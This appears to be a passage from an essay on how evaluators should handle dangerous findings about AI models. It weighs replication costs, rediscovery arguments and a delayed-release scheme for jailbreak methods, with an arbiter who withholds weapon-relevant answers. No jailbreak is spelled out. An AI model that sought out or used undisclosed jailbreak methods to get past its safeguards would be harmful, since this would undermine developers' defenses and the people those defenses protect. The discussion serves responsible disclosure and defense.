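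Repeating the study might cost as much as the original and delay a release by weeks. Few people are qualified to do it, so the two teams may know each other and share blind spots. A model could also perform well with the harmless microbe and poorly with the dangerous one, or the reverse. The fingerprint would take almost no effort to create, but it would prove only that the report was unchanged, not that it was accurate.

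Finally, someone else may soon rediscover the secret. The Brown students made this argument about GPT-2, and the WHO meeting heard a similar one about the details missing from the bird flu papers. But secrecy still delays an attacker who would need two years to rediscover a method. Shevlane and Dafoe add that it is a mistake to consider only the most capable attackers, because a government laboratory may be able to work out a method that a lone beginner never could. They also reject the excuse that another group will publish soon anyway, because every group could use it. Researchers should instead ask what they would want the whole field to do.

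Delayed release is a reasonable compromise. If attackers have a 50% chance each year of discovering a certain jailbreak on their own, the chance that it stays secret is about 71% over six months (0.5^0.5) but only about 3% over five years (0.5⁵). A six-month delay therefore makes sense if the developer needs three months to block the jailbreak, but relying on five years of secrecy doesn't. The evaluators could publish the finding at once and set a date for releasing the method. Before that date, the arbiter would check whether the method still worked. The arbiter would also withhold any answers that explained how to make a weapon, since blocking the jailbreak wouldn't make those answers harmless.

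During the delay, independent researchers who might have found a better defense can't study the method. The arbiter also has to keep reviewing old cases, and developers will ask for extensions, some of which they won't need. A few findings will never be safe to publish. In those cases, the arbiter should say publicly that it is withholding something and why.
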